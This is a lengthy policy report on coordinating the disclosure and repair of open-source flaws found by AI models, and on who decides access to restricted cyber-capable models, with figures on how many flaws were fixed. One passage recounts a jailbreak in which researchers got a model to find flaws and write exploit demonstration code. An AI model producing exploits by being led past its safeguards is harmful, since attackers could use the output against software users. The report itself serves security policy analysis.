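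In Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026), Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of both Akrites and OpenSSF, says he expects reports from Glasswing members and other coalitions as well as from Akrites' own members. He says anyone who wants the team's help must submit a patch with the report. This should discourage people who scan hundreds of projects and leave the repairs to volunteers. It also excludes researchers who can prove a serious flaw but don't know the code well enough to fix it.

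The team first ranks the reports by priority. It then checks the proof of concept and the proposed fix, merges duplicates and sets an embargo that follows the project's own policy. Its engineers contact the maintainers and submit the patch for review. Akrites publishes the details after the embargo ends and the project has accepted the patch. Robinson's outline does not cover what happens if the maintainers reject the patch.

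Maintainers have a say over the repair and the embargo, but less over which flaws the team handles first. The team sets that order using lists that members define, and gives priority to reports from two commercial schemes, Athena and Lightwell. Members pay for the engineers, so their influence over the work is reasonable. But a flaw in software used by clinics in poor countries could wait behind one that worries a bank.

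The Decoder's *Linux Foundation and 20 tech giants launch Akrites to fix open-source flaws* reports that every case starts at TLP:RED, the strictest level of a standard system for labelling sensitive information, so at first only the team assigned to the case can see the unfixed flaw. Help Net Security's *Critical open-source projects get a new security framework* (2026) describes procedures for then contacting affected organisations before publication. Akrites's founders also promised to help critical infrastructure install patches before attackers can strike, but they haven't set out in their launch documents which operators will be told early, or how long before everyone else.

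Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, doubted that secrecy still helps. If one person's AI model can find a flaw, so can an attacker's, and an embargo may only delay the fix. Robinson estimated that about 30% of the reports Akrites had received were duplicates, which suggests that separate searches often find the same flaws. Another participant replied that once the easy flaws are gone, finding real ones takes someone who knows the project and can guide the model carefully. Both may be right about different flaws. Embargoes could therefore be short for flaws that several people have already reported and longer for those that took expert guidance to find.

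### The dispute over "maintainer of last resort"

Akrites also promised to act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages with no active maintainer, by publishing fixes for the latest version itself. On 31 July Eli Schwartz, a Gentoo Linux contributor, complained about this in the oss-security mailing list thread *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*. Schwartz had heard that Akrites would take on this role whenever a project didn't fix its software "fast enough".

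Wheeler (2026) replied that the official wording was narrower. Under that wording, the role covers only packages without an active maintainer, and other fixes go back to each project "on maintainers' terms". David Wheeler works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, and said he wasn't speaking for it.

Sebastian Pipping (2026) then asked for an official clarification of what "active" meant. He pointed out that the announcement refers to "no active maintainer", not just "no maintainer", so someone has to decide how many weeks without a fix, or without any change to the code, make a maintainer inactive. In their open letter, the founders had promised to step in when a package "has no one maintaining it", which would cover fewer projects.

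Francis Perron, the director of Akrites' response team, gave the official reply a day later (Perron, 2026). He didn't define "active", but he wrote that the team would try to involve maintainers early and use projects' existing reporting processes, and that by default it would have a patch ready before approaching them.

Greg KH (2026), the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, suggested that Akrites might use the method in an article on Alpha-Omega's website, "Weekend at Bernie's". Nesbitt (2026), in *weekend at bernies*, had published an analysis with the same title on his own site in May. It examined 5,874 repositories behind heavily used packages and put each into one of four groups:

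| Group | What happened in the past year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Regular commits by people, or a release | 48.8% |
| Dormant | Little development, but someone with write access responded or made a change | 20.2% |
| Dead | The owner had archived the project, or people raised issues or proposed changes and nobody with write access acted | 12.1% |
| Unknown | No activity, and nobody had asked for anything | 18.9% |

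If Akrites counted only dead projects as unmaintained, its promise would cover 713 of these repositories. If it counted everything outside the active group, the promise would cover about 3,000, including many finished libraries whose maintainers would answer a serious report. Unknown projects are the hardest to classify. As with a lab's eligibility check, the fairest test is to contact the maintainer. Akrites could treat a project as unmaintained only if nobody responds within a published period, and could shorten that period for a flaw that attackers are already using.

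Others disagreed about whether Akrites has the right to step in at all. Shepherd (2026) objected that an inactive project keeps its copyright, and that its licence may let others publish a modified copy without letting them use the project's name. Rainbolt (2026) considered this a quibble and gave the example of cJSON, an unmaintained library in which AI had found many flaws and whose users would stay vulnerable if nobody stepped in. If a licence required a new name, the Linux Foundation could rename its copy, as it did with Valkey, a successor to the Redis database.

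Releasing a fix under a new name solves the legal problem, but the fix doesn't reach people who install the old package, and every program that uses it has to switch. Package registries such as npm give each name to whoever registered it, and Nesbitt found 1,414 dead or dormant packages with just one account that could publish a new version. Akrites can write a patch for these, but if the account's owner has disappeared, it needs the registry's cooperation to publish the patch under the original name.

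### Gold Eagle and Athena

The White House launched Gold Eagle in July 2026 as a government clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The Treasury, the Department of War and the US cybersecurity agency CISA manage it. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, AI developers and infrastructure operators can take part voluntarily. They share findings and coordinate their scans so that they don't all search the same software.

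Gold Eagle accepts AI-enabled reports, while CISA tells people with ordinary reports to keep using VINCE, an existing platform from Carnegie Mellon University. Gold Eagle also discloses flaws through VINCE, and Akrites is building its own platform on the same software. Software vendors, system operators, federal agencies and critical infrastructure receive the validated findings. The alert doesn't specify whether operators hear about a flaw before a fix exists. The Department of War is one of Gold Eagle's managers, and armed forces can use unfixed flaws in attacks, so maintainers have good reason to want clear limits on who may use their reports.

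Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* predicted that open-source maintainers would be heavily involved, but neither account describes giving them a seat in Gold Eagle's management or a right to set disclosure dates.

Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, argued in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that the plan can prevent duplicate work only among its participants, while everyone else will keep scanning and reporting directly to maintainers. She also argued that a central store of unfixed flaws gives attackers one very valuable target, and that no central body can set one order for installing fixes that suits a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. She thought the plan could be useful with enough money and good procedures, and wanted governments to fund the maintainers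 who do the repairs.

Moussouris's point about a central target also applies to Akrites, which planned a security audit and a penetration test of its platform before opening it. In August, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" of flaws, which is a fair argument for having a central body rank them by how easily attackers can use them. Moussouris's objection about priorities still stands, because only the hospital knows which of its machines it can safely restart today.

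She also complained that Gold Eagle overlaps with Akrites, Athena and Lightwell. Máirín Duffy, an engineer who works on Lightwell at Red Hat, told Infosecurity Magazine that she thought every such effort added something. That is easier to accept for fixes than for reports, because a maintainer who hears about the same flaw from three coalitions has three messages to answer.

In June, the software company Chainguard announced Athena, a coalition of companies that pool flaws they have found, some through Glasswing and Daybreak. Chainguard fixes the affected packages privately and gives members the repaired versions before disclosure. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, lists coordinated disclosure to the original projects as the last step. If the work happens in that order, a volunteer could learn of a flaw in her own library after large companies have installed the fix. Members are safer sooner,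 but other users remain exposed while more companies know about the flaw and could leak it.

Access to a restricted model can also determine who gets help with repairs. Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, has a premium service that backports fixes, adapting them to the older versions of software that large companies still run. Duffy said customers need access to a model like Mythos or GPT Cyber, and findings from it, to use this service. Companies without such a model can subscribe to a separate stream of repaired packages, which IBM offers free to some universities and charities.

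### Direct and indirect access compared

| | Direct access | Constrained product | Engineers or a coordinating body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse risk | The user can steer the model towards an attack | The user chooses the code but not the prompts | Fewer people steer the model, but they hold many unfixed flaws |
| Speed | Starts after approval, and the maintainer does the work | Findings arrive quickly, and the maintainer still has to check them | Starts when the project reaches the front of the queue, with less work left for the maintainer |
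| Learning | The maintainer can ask why and test other ideas | Limited to the explanation supplied | Good if engineers work with the maintainer, poor if only a patch arrives |
| Control over disclosure | With the maintainer, for flaws she finds herself | With whoever runs the scan | Shared, under the intermediary's rules |

With a model's help, the volunteer from the previous section, who has two hours a week, needs five and a half weeks to confirm and fix a serious flaw. If someone sends her a tested patch that takes three hours to review, she needs a week and a half. Indirect help is faster if the patch reaches her within four weeks of the date she could have started using the model. For a project far down a waiting list for patches, direct access may be quicker, even though it leaves its maintainer with more work.

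Direct access is more useful to maintainers who will face many more reports. Someone who has questioned a model about ten flaws in her own code will probably judge the eleventh faster, whereas receiving ten finished patches may teach her little. Patch the Planet comes closest to combining direct access with finished patches, because the maintainer works with an engineer for a week and the project keeps the tests. One participant said the review had uncovered decades-old design decisions that the project should have documented.

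Who controls disclosure depends more on the terms of a scan than on the technology. A maintainer who scans her own project is the first to learn of any vulnerabilities and can choose when to disclose them. But if a company scans a product that contains her library, she finds out only if the company tells her. Labs and their partners could make prompt, private reporting to the original project a condition of every scan. They could also require their customers to follow the maintainer's disclosure policy where one exists, as Akrites has promised to do.

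## Who decides, and what a refused applicant can do

A maintainer who needs to query the model directly, instead of waiting for someone else's patch, must first be approved as a user. For most tiers, the lab alone decides. The US government helps review applications for Anthropic's highest tier, and in June 2026 the government cut off users Anthropic had already chosen. Critics want independent bodies to have a say in these decisions, and some open-source projects already let trusted members vouch for newcomers.

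### The lab as judge

A lab has practical advantages in judging applications because it knows what its model can do, and it can watch approved users and remove them quickly. Anthropic began with a small group of chosen partners and widened it in stages. In October, it said it aimed to get these capabilities to defenders "as widely as we responsibly can".

Anthropic's current rules are much more open than Glasswing's were in April, because anyone on a paid plan can now apply for the lowest tier. But Anthropic still makes nearly all the decisions and reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

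Research papers such as *Asymmetry by Design* and *Superintelligence Strategy* argued for restricted access before these programmes began. Their arguments support checking users, but that doesn't mean a lab should decide who qualifies. Only the lab can adjust or close an account, so it has to enforce the decision, but another body could make it, much as a pharmacist dispenses what a doctor has prescribed.

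A lab's own interests can also bias its decisions about who gets access. Wrongly approving an applicant embarrasses the lab more than wrongly refusing one, so it has a reason to be too strict with applicants it doesn't know. Large companies may get more lenient treatment because they are its customers.

In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an April essay on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and a co-author accepted that Anthropic seemed to be acting responsibly. But they objected that a private company was deciding which critical infrastructure to defend first, and that the people who would suffer from its mistakes had no say.

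They also doubted that 50 large organisations had the right knowledge. Models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and the makers of that software got access. Medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems resemble that data less. An attacker who understands such a system could supply the knowledge the model lacks, while the specialists who might defend it had no access.

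Outsiders couldn't check whether the danger justified the restriction, because Anthropic had published its successes without the rate of false alarms. Schneier and his co-author asked for independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, but not for a general release.

Anthropic has since answered part of the second objection. A medical-device researcher can now apply alone for Defense Access, though not for the tiers that allow realistic attacks. The essay also includes evidence that weakens its own complaint about exclusion, because the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's examples with smaller public models. If the restricted model was only slightly better, the people left out lost less, but the objection about who should make such choices doesn't depend on how good the model is.

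The best argument in the labs' favour is that someone OpenAI refuses can apply to Anthropic. Several users in OpenAI's support forum say Anthropic accepted them after OpenAI refused them. Competition protects applicants as long as the labs use different criteria, but it wouldn't help someone with no valid government ID, because both labs check ID.

### OpenAI's claim that it shouldn't be the only judge

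OpenAI presented its approach as the opposite of Anthropic's when it opened its programme to vetted federal, state and local government bodies. Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, told CNN that OpenAI didn't believe it "should be the sole determinants of who gets access to our tools" (Gold, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). Baker wanted to help everyone who needs cyber defence, including those who can't pay as much as the largest companies.

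Thousands of people have been able to apply to OpenAI for access. Under its current rules, OpenAI still judges whether an organisation is suitable, and it does not publish what evidence is enough. Persona, the outside company that runs checks for OpenAI, supplies information for the decision but does not help make it.

When the US government took part in choosing who got access, OpenAI objected. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT‑5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who was taking part. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not expected restrictions as severe as government approval of each customer and a limit of about 20 partners. OpenAI wrote that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users. This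 objection is compatible with Baker's position if Baker meant that objective criteria should decide who gets access, not that a second gatekeeper should be added.

### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

The government's formal role began on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers can then volunteer to give the government such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and to choose those partners with the government. The order also led to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse and directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable tools.

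The order states that the relevant section does not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing a model. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable was on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

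According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a government letter at 5:21 pm on a Friday ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals. The letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic said it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports, citing Axios, that officials had already tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

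The dispute was about a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others with the Amazon report could check it. According to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), the government worried more broadly about misuse by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

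The government let some US organisations regain access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic announced that it had restored Mythos too, but it was still negotiating access for many of its Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. Some early testers, including the industrial security company Dragos, had kept the older Mythos preview, according to Constantin.

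Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It acknowledged that the filter would block harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so ordinary programmers are still affected by a dispute about a technique that, on Anthropic's evidence, gave attackers nothing new.

### The case for government review

Joint review with the government makes sense for Specialized Access, where users test power grids and payment networks and a wrong approval could be disastrous. A government may know that an applicant works for a foreign intelligence service when a lab has no way to find out. It can also apply one rule to every company, and voters can remove it, which they can't do to a lab's management.

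But governments also attack computers. The NSA, whose director sets the threshold under the June order, both protects American systems and gathers foreign intelligence, so it may benefit from flaws that defenders want to fix. An administration can also use access to reward friends and punish critics. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points to the administration's long legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts. It also gives a hypothetical example in which officials name one political party a "trusted partner" and refuse the other. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, and it accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos too.

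Such suspicions are hard to settle because the administration declined to publish the voluntary framework it finished in August. Semafor quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calling the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report that the government would have to approve lists of early partners, which a White House official denied. An organisation that fails to get early access can't tell whether the lab or the government kept it out.

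The usual answer to these objections is a law with published criteria and a right to go to court. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and a possible congressional override. Anthropic, too, says a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic doesn't offer all of that to applicants for its own security access. A lab can reasonably use a lighter procedure, because turning down one customer does less damage than withdrawing a product from everyone. But a refused applicant has the same need to know the reasons as a lab whose model is restricted.

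Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that courts would quickly stop any attempt to run a permit system under the June order without a statute to authorise it. That may be right, but it did little to help users in June. The Commerce Department used export controls instead, Anthropic complied at once, and the government lifted the controls in less than three weeks.

### Applicants outside the United States

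European governments had trouble getting access well before June. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico surveyed eight national cyber agencies in April. Only Germany's said it was in talks with Anthropic, and it hadn't been able to test the model. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it and published its results.

An applicant's prospects can depend heavily on factors other than its merits, as the case of ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, shows. The EU obtained OpenAI's GPT‑5.5‑Cyber in May. Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos later that month, but then told the European Commission that it needed permission from the US government, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. The export controls came next. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release*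 (2026) reported on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5, but not the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's institute, one of the first outside testers of the original model, hadn't received 5.1 either. Less than a month later, Anthropic included Mythos 5.1 in Defense Access, which is open to individual applicants but has tighter safeguards than Glasswing partners have.

While its talks with Anthropic dragged on, ENISA did useful work with OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says the agency used them to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and that fixes are now available for all four. OpenAI has also given its cyber models to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, to NATO, and to Ukraine's digital ministry. Its announcement is partly an advertisement, but it shows that a US lab could serve allied governments during that time.

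Private applicants abroad have less information about whether they are eligible. OpenAI accepts individuals only from regions it supports. For Claude for Open Source, Anthropic requires residence in a country where it offers Claude and excludes people under US sanctions or export restrictions. Its instructions for the Cyber Verification Program don't list eligible countries. In early October Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government to make more organisations eligible "both in the US and internationally". A water company in Brazil or Kenya can't tell from this whether it is eligible for Specialized Access.

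Allies responded by asking for access and by planning to need it less. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, connects the June cut-off with Europe's push for its own AI and with a group of British companies planning a national model. It also warns that countries left out may turn to open-weight Chinese models. The link to the European plans is loose, since such a project takes more than a few days to prepare. The warning about Chinese models is more convincing after the release of GLM‑5.3, which gives foreign defenders a capable alternative that US officials cannot switch off.

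Criticism also came from inside the US. In HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, Representative Trahan argues that the government shouldn't have withheld Mythos from its Five Eyes intelligence partners, which include Australia and Britain. David Wroe, an Australian AI security specialist, welcomed her argument but said he understood Washington's caution. A rule that excludes applicants by country is easiest to defend where the local government could seize the access or would refuse to prosecute an abuser. The US has long shared secrets with its Five Eyes partners, so neither reason explains their exclusion very well.

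### Independent accreditors

An accreditor could assess an applicant once, and every lab could then accept the result. Anthropic already does a limited version of this for testing firms that apply for Red Team Access. A firm can show evidence of its work with accreditation from CREST or the British government's CHECK scheme, or as an assessor under FedRAMP, the US scheme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. Anthropic still makes its own decision on each firm.

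A stronger arrangement would require the lab to admit anyone with the accreditation unless it could give a specific reason not to. The accreditor wouldn't lose a sale by refusing a lab's biggest customer, and a two-person firm would have to complete the paperwork only once. RUSI makes a related case for common industry standards, arguing that a government can more easily pressure a lab that negotiates alone.

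Accreditors have their own conflict of interest. They usually earn fees from the firms they approve, and a body controlled by its members may set expensive standards that keep out new competitors. Labs could reduce both problems by paying the fees into a common fund and having someone else recheck a random sample of approvals. They would also have to exempt volunteers from the fees, or accreditation would exclude the same maintainers that company-based rules already do.

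A shared accreditor's mistakes could also affect every participating programme instead of one. If it approved a criminal, that person could get into all of them. Labs could limit the damage by sharing news of removals as quickly as they accept approvals, though a falsely accused researcher could then lose access everywhere just as quickly.

Schneier and his co-author propose a smaller change, independent audits. An auditor could examine a sample of a lab's decisions and report whether similar applicants got similar answers, but it wouldn't approve applicants itself. Audits wouldn't delay decisions, but a wrongly refused applicant would benefit only if the lab then reopened the case.

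### Vouching by the security community

The linux-distros mailing list has relied on vouching for years. Vouching would especially help students without published findings and pseudonymous researchers. These applicants lack the documents that labs prefer, but a colleague may know, for instance, that the applicant once kept an unfixed flaw secret for three months.

People vouch for their friends, so a community with few members from Africa or South America will rarely vouch for anyone there. Vouching can also fail against a patient attacker such as Jia Tan, who could easily have found a sponsor in 2023.

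A lab could require one sponsor from outside the applicant's own project and let anyone active on a public mailing list qualify as a sponsor, as Openwall does. It would also have to decide what happens to a sponsor whose candidate misuses the model. If sponsors lose their own access, most will vouch only for close friends. Taking away their right to vouch is a milder penalty that still gives them a reason to be careful. With these limits, vouching is good enough for the lowest tier, where the model's safeguards still block most attacks, but too weak by itself for exploit development.

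### After a refusal

Anthropic treats applicants to its two programmes very differently. The table also includes what OpenAI's support staff told a rejected applicant to Trusted Access for Cyber in a forum reply. The reply is undated and may not describe the current Daybreak rules.

| | Cyber Verification Program | Claude for Open Source | OpenAI Trusted Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| News of a refusal | By email | None | On-screen message |
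| Reasons | None promised | None | Support can't give them |
| Time to decision | Target of two days for Defense and two weeks for Red Team, none for Specialized | No commitment | Not stated |
| Trying again | After seven days | No procedure after a refusal, and repeats may be ignored | Not allowed |
| Appeal | None described | None, all decisions are final | None |
| Withdrawal | At Anthropic's discretion, for activity that breaks its policies | For fraud, abuse or risk to Anthropic, among other grounds | Not stated |

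Anthropic tells applicants to its Cyber Verification Program the result, and those it refuses can reapply a week later with better evidence. It suggests checking for the most common mistakes, such as applying from the wrong account or as a business instead of an individual. Applicants can't correct an application after submitting it, so a mistake can delay them by more than a week.

Reapplying helps an applicant who forgot a document, but it does little for one whose sound evidence the reviewer misjudged, because the same company considers the same evidence and doesn't have to explain what was missing. Anthropic has also removed the list of general grounds for refusal that it published in early October.

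The terms of Anthropic's Claude for Open Source programme rule out any appeal or review. Anthropic contacts only successful applicants and doesn't promise an answer by any date, so a maintainer who has heard nothing for two months can't tell whether her application is pending or has been refused. If she applies again to find out, Anthropic may discard the second application as a duplicate.

The difference is partly reasonable, because Claude for Open Source gives away a limited number of free subscriptions and refused applicants can still buy one. But Mythos models cost extra on the cheapest paid plan, so a volunteer without the free subscription may be unable to afford the security access she is eligible for. In any case, sending a short refusal email would take Anthropic almost no effort.

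In the OpenAI thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a poster says they do security research for a large company and had joined Anthropic's programme without trouble. Persona accepted their identity, but OpenAI's page then showed a message that they couldn't be verified or weren't eligible, with a prompt to retry. Each retry failed. Support replied that it couldn't override or explain the result, and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. After further complaints, staff agreed to keep looking into the case through a support ticket.

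Another user, in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, had been a member since April. Their work account couldn't use OpenAI's new compulsory login settings, so support suggested opening a personal account, which OpenAI then refused to verify. A third user, in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, reports losing access after resubscribing. These complaints show that a software fault and a deliberate refusal can look identical to the applicant, who has no way to get either corrected. They don't show how common the problem is, because people whose applications go smoothly seldom post in a support forum.

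Approved users whose requests are blocked have a better remedy than refused applicants. In an email that Fintable (2026) published in September, Anthropic's safeguards team invites users to submit the details of wrongly blocked requests through a form and promises to review each block. Anthropic could offer a similar review to applicants it has refused.

Nobody has set out a comparable route for an organisation that fails the joint review for Specialized Access. The June executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. This provision is standard in executive orders and doesn't exclude a claim under another law, but an applicant would first have to find out that the government was responsible for the refusal.

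### A fair procedure and its costs

These cases suggest five requirements. None of them obliges a lab to admit anybody.

| Requirement | Cost in speed | Cost in security |
|---|---|---|
| Tell every applicant the result, and give a date by which to expect it | Almost none, since an automatic message is enough | Almost none |
| State the ground for refusal, such as identity, evidence of work, country or intended use | A little, because the reviewer has to pick one | A dishonest applicant learns which part of the story to improve |
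| Let applicants correct mistakes and try again | More applications to read | Persistent attackers get more attempts, so the lab needs a limit |
| Have someone who didn't make the first decision hear appeals | The most expensive in staff time | Some attackers will talk their way in |
| After suspending a user, explain why and review the decision by a fixed date | None before the suspension, some staff time afterwards | A user under investigation learns that the lab has noticed something |

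Labs can meet the second requirement without revealing secrets. If a refusal rests on intelligence the lab can't share, the lab can tell the applicant so and let an outside reviewer with a security clearance see the intelligence. Specialized Access has few enough applicants to make this practical.

The downside of appeals depends on the tier. In the invented programme described earlier, the first check rejected 995 honest applicants and 40 malicious ones. If they all appeal, and the second reviewer admits 60% of the honest people and 10% of the malicious ones, the programme gains 597 honest users and four attackers. If each honest user's defensive work is worth one unit, appeals do more good than harm as long as each attacker does less than about 149 units of damage (597 ÷ 4). At an hour per case, the 1,035 appeals would take one person about 26 weeks.

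An appeal to a second reviewer is worthwhile when access adds only a few units to the damage an attacker could do anyway. If a model that writes complete exploits lets each attacker do 1,000 units of damage, the appeal does more good than harm only if the second reviewer admits fewer than one in 67 of the malicious applicants. A lab could therefore offer a quick appeal for the lowest tier and require new evidence for the others.

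A suspension should come before the explanation, because a user with a week's warning can use it to copy exploits. A government with real evidence of an imminent attack should also suspend access first. But the case for leaving a restriction unexplained weakens the longer it lasts. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court held that a film censorship board had to license a film promptly or go to court itself to stop the showing. Courts haven't settled whether an AI model's answers deserve the same protection as a film, but the rule would have suited the June case. The Commerce Department could have suspended access on the Friday evening, but would have had to show a judge within days why foreign defenders should stay cut off.

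## Measuring whether eligibility rules improve defence

The break-even calculations for vetting and appeals counted each honest user's defensive work as one made-up unit. To replace that unit with a measured value, a lab would need to know how much admitting a particular kind of applicant improved software security. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published an estimate. Anthropic does publish running totals of the flaws its models find, and several maintainers have described what happened when they received reports of such flaws.

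### From a flaw found to a fix installed

A programme can count the flaws that its users find, confirm and report, the fixes that maintainers or vendors release, and the machines that have those fixes installed. Only the last count measures a defensive outcome, meaning a change in exposure to attack, because the others can grow for months while all the affected machines remain vulnerable.

Even a count of installed fixes should be compared with what would have happened without the programme. Suppose a programme gets a fix onto a million machines 30 days earlier than they would otherwise have had it, which removes 30 million machine-days of exposure. If another researcher's report would have led to the same fix just a week later, the programme removed only 7 million.

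### What Glasswing found and what maintainers fixed

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic's roughly 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic repeated the figure on 2 June. It didn't say how many of these flaws the partners had fixed, so the project's best-known figure can't be used to calculate a fix rate.

Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects is better documented. In its May update, Anthropic wrote that the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75.

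Those numbers give two very different fix rates. Dividing the 75 fixes by the 530 reports gives 14%, the share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed. Dividing by the 1,587 confirmed flaws gives less than 5%, but many of those had not yet reached a maintainer. The lower figure is also rough, because Anthropic had sent 175 of the 530 reports without an independent check, at maintainers' request.

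*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the totals for flaws of every severity from Anthropic's public dashboard that week. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, and 97 had been fixed. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had fixed 629 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Date | Flaws counted | Fixed | Divided by | Share fixed |
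|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | High and critical | 75 | 530 reported | 14% |
| 22 May | High and critical | 75 | 1,587 confirmed | 4.7% |
| 22 May | All severities | 97 | 1,596 reported | 6.1% |
| 2 November | All severities | 629 | 5,087 reported | 12.4% |
| 2 November | All severities | 629 | 37,966 found | 1.7% |

Between May and November, the share of reported flaws with a fix rose from 6.1% to 12.4%, while the number without a known fix rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers were fixing more flaws, but not as fast as Anthropic was reporting them.

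The figures for the two dates aren't perfectly comparable. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some November totals were lower than October's because the company had stopped counting duplicates of its own findings. Many of the November reports were also recent, so there had been less time to fix those flaws. A fairer measure would be the share of one month's reported flaws that were fixed within 90 days, the period Anthropic normally allows before publishing details.

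Anthropic also has a backlog. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 of these to maintainers. It had sent another 3,225 without the firms' check. The more than 4,000 confirmed findings it hadn't sent include duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says many real flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

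In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic had given three explanations in May: most of the 90-day periods had barely started, some maintainers release fixes without announcing them, and the reports were adding to an overloaded system. The later figures suggest that time helped, but that overload was still more than a minor cause.

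The May update also reports that serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws that maintainers had already patched, so it leaves out the slow cases and shouldn't be used to predict when the rest will be patched.

### An outside check on the figures

Anthropic's public ledger lists each finding only by its hash until the disclosure period ends. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ledger with the dashboard when the project was nearly five months old. The dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws and the ledger showed 202. Part of the gap may be deliberate, since Anthropic withholds a flaw's details for about 45 days after a fix to give users time to update. But the separate lists of CVE identifiers also didn't match, and Garrity suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger closely.

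Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of the findings it checked were real, because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. This is weak evidence of false alarms, since Anthropic withdraws an entry when it edits the details, because the edited text needs a new hash. But Anthropic defines "real" generously. A finding counts even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer decides it isn't worth fixing.

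The comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Any total of "high- or critical-severity flaws" therefore depends heavily on who rated them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and so has some interest in showing that other people's data is poor, but readers can check these ratings in the public ledger.

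Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. These flaws still appear among the programme's discoveries, although finding them improved nobody's security.

### Owners fix faster

The May update compares patching by companies and open-source maintainers, which bears directly on who should have access. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched its scanning product, Claude Security, companies used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. They used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a public model weaker than Mythos. By then, open-source maintainers had fixed 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

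Anthropic attributes most of the difference to ownership. A company can repair its own code at once, while an open-source fix usually needs a private disclosure and a volunteer. This supports choosing users by their responsibility for code. The comparison is loose, though, because Anthropic didn't publish how many flaws the companies had found or how serious the 2,100 were, and paid staff did much of the work.

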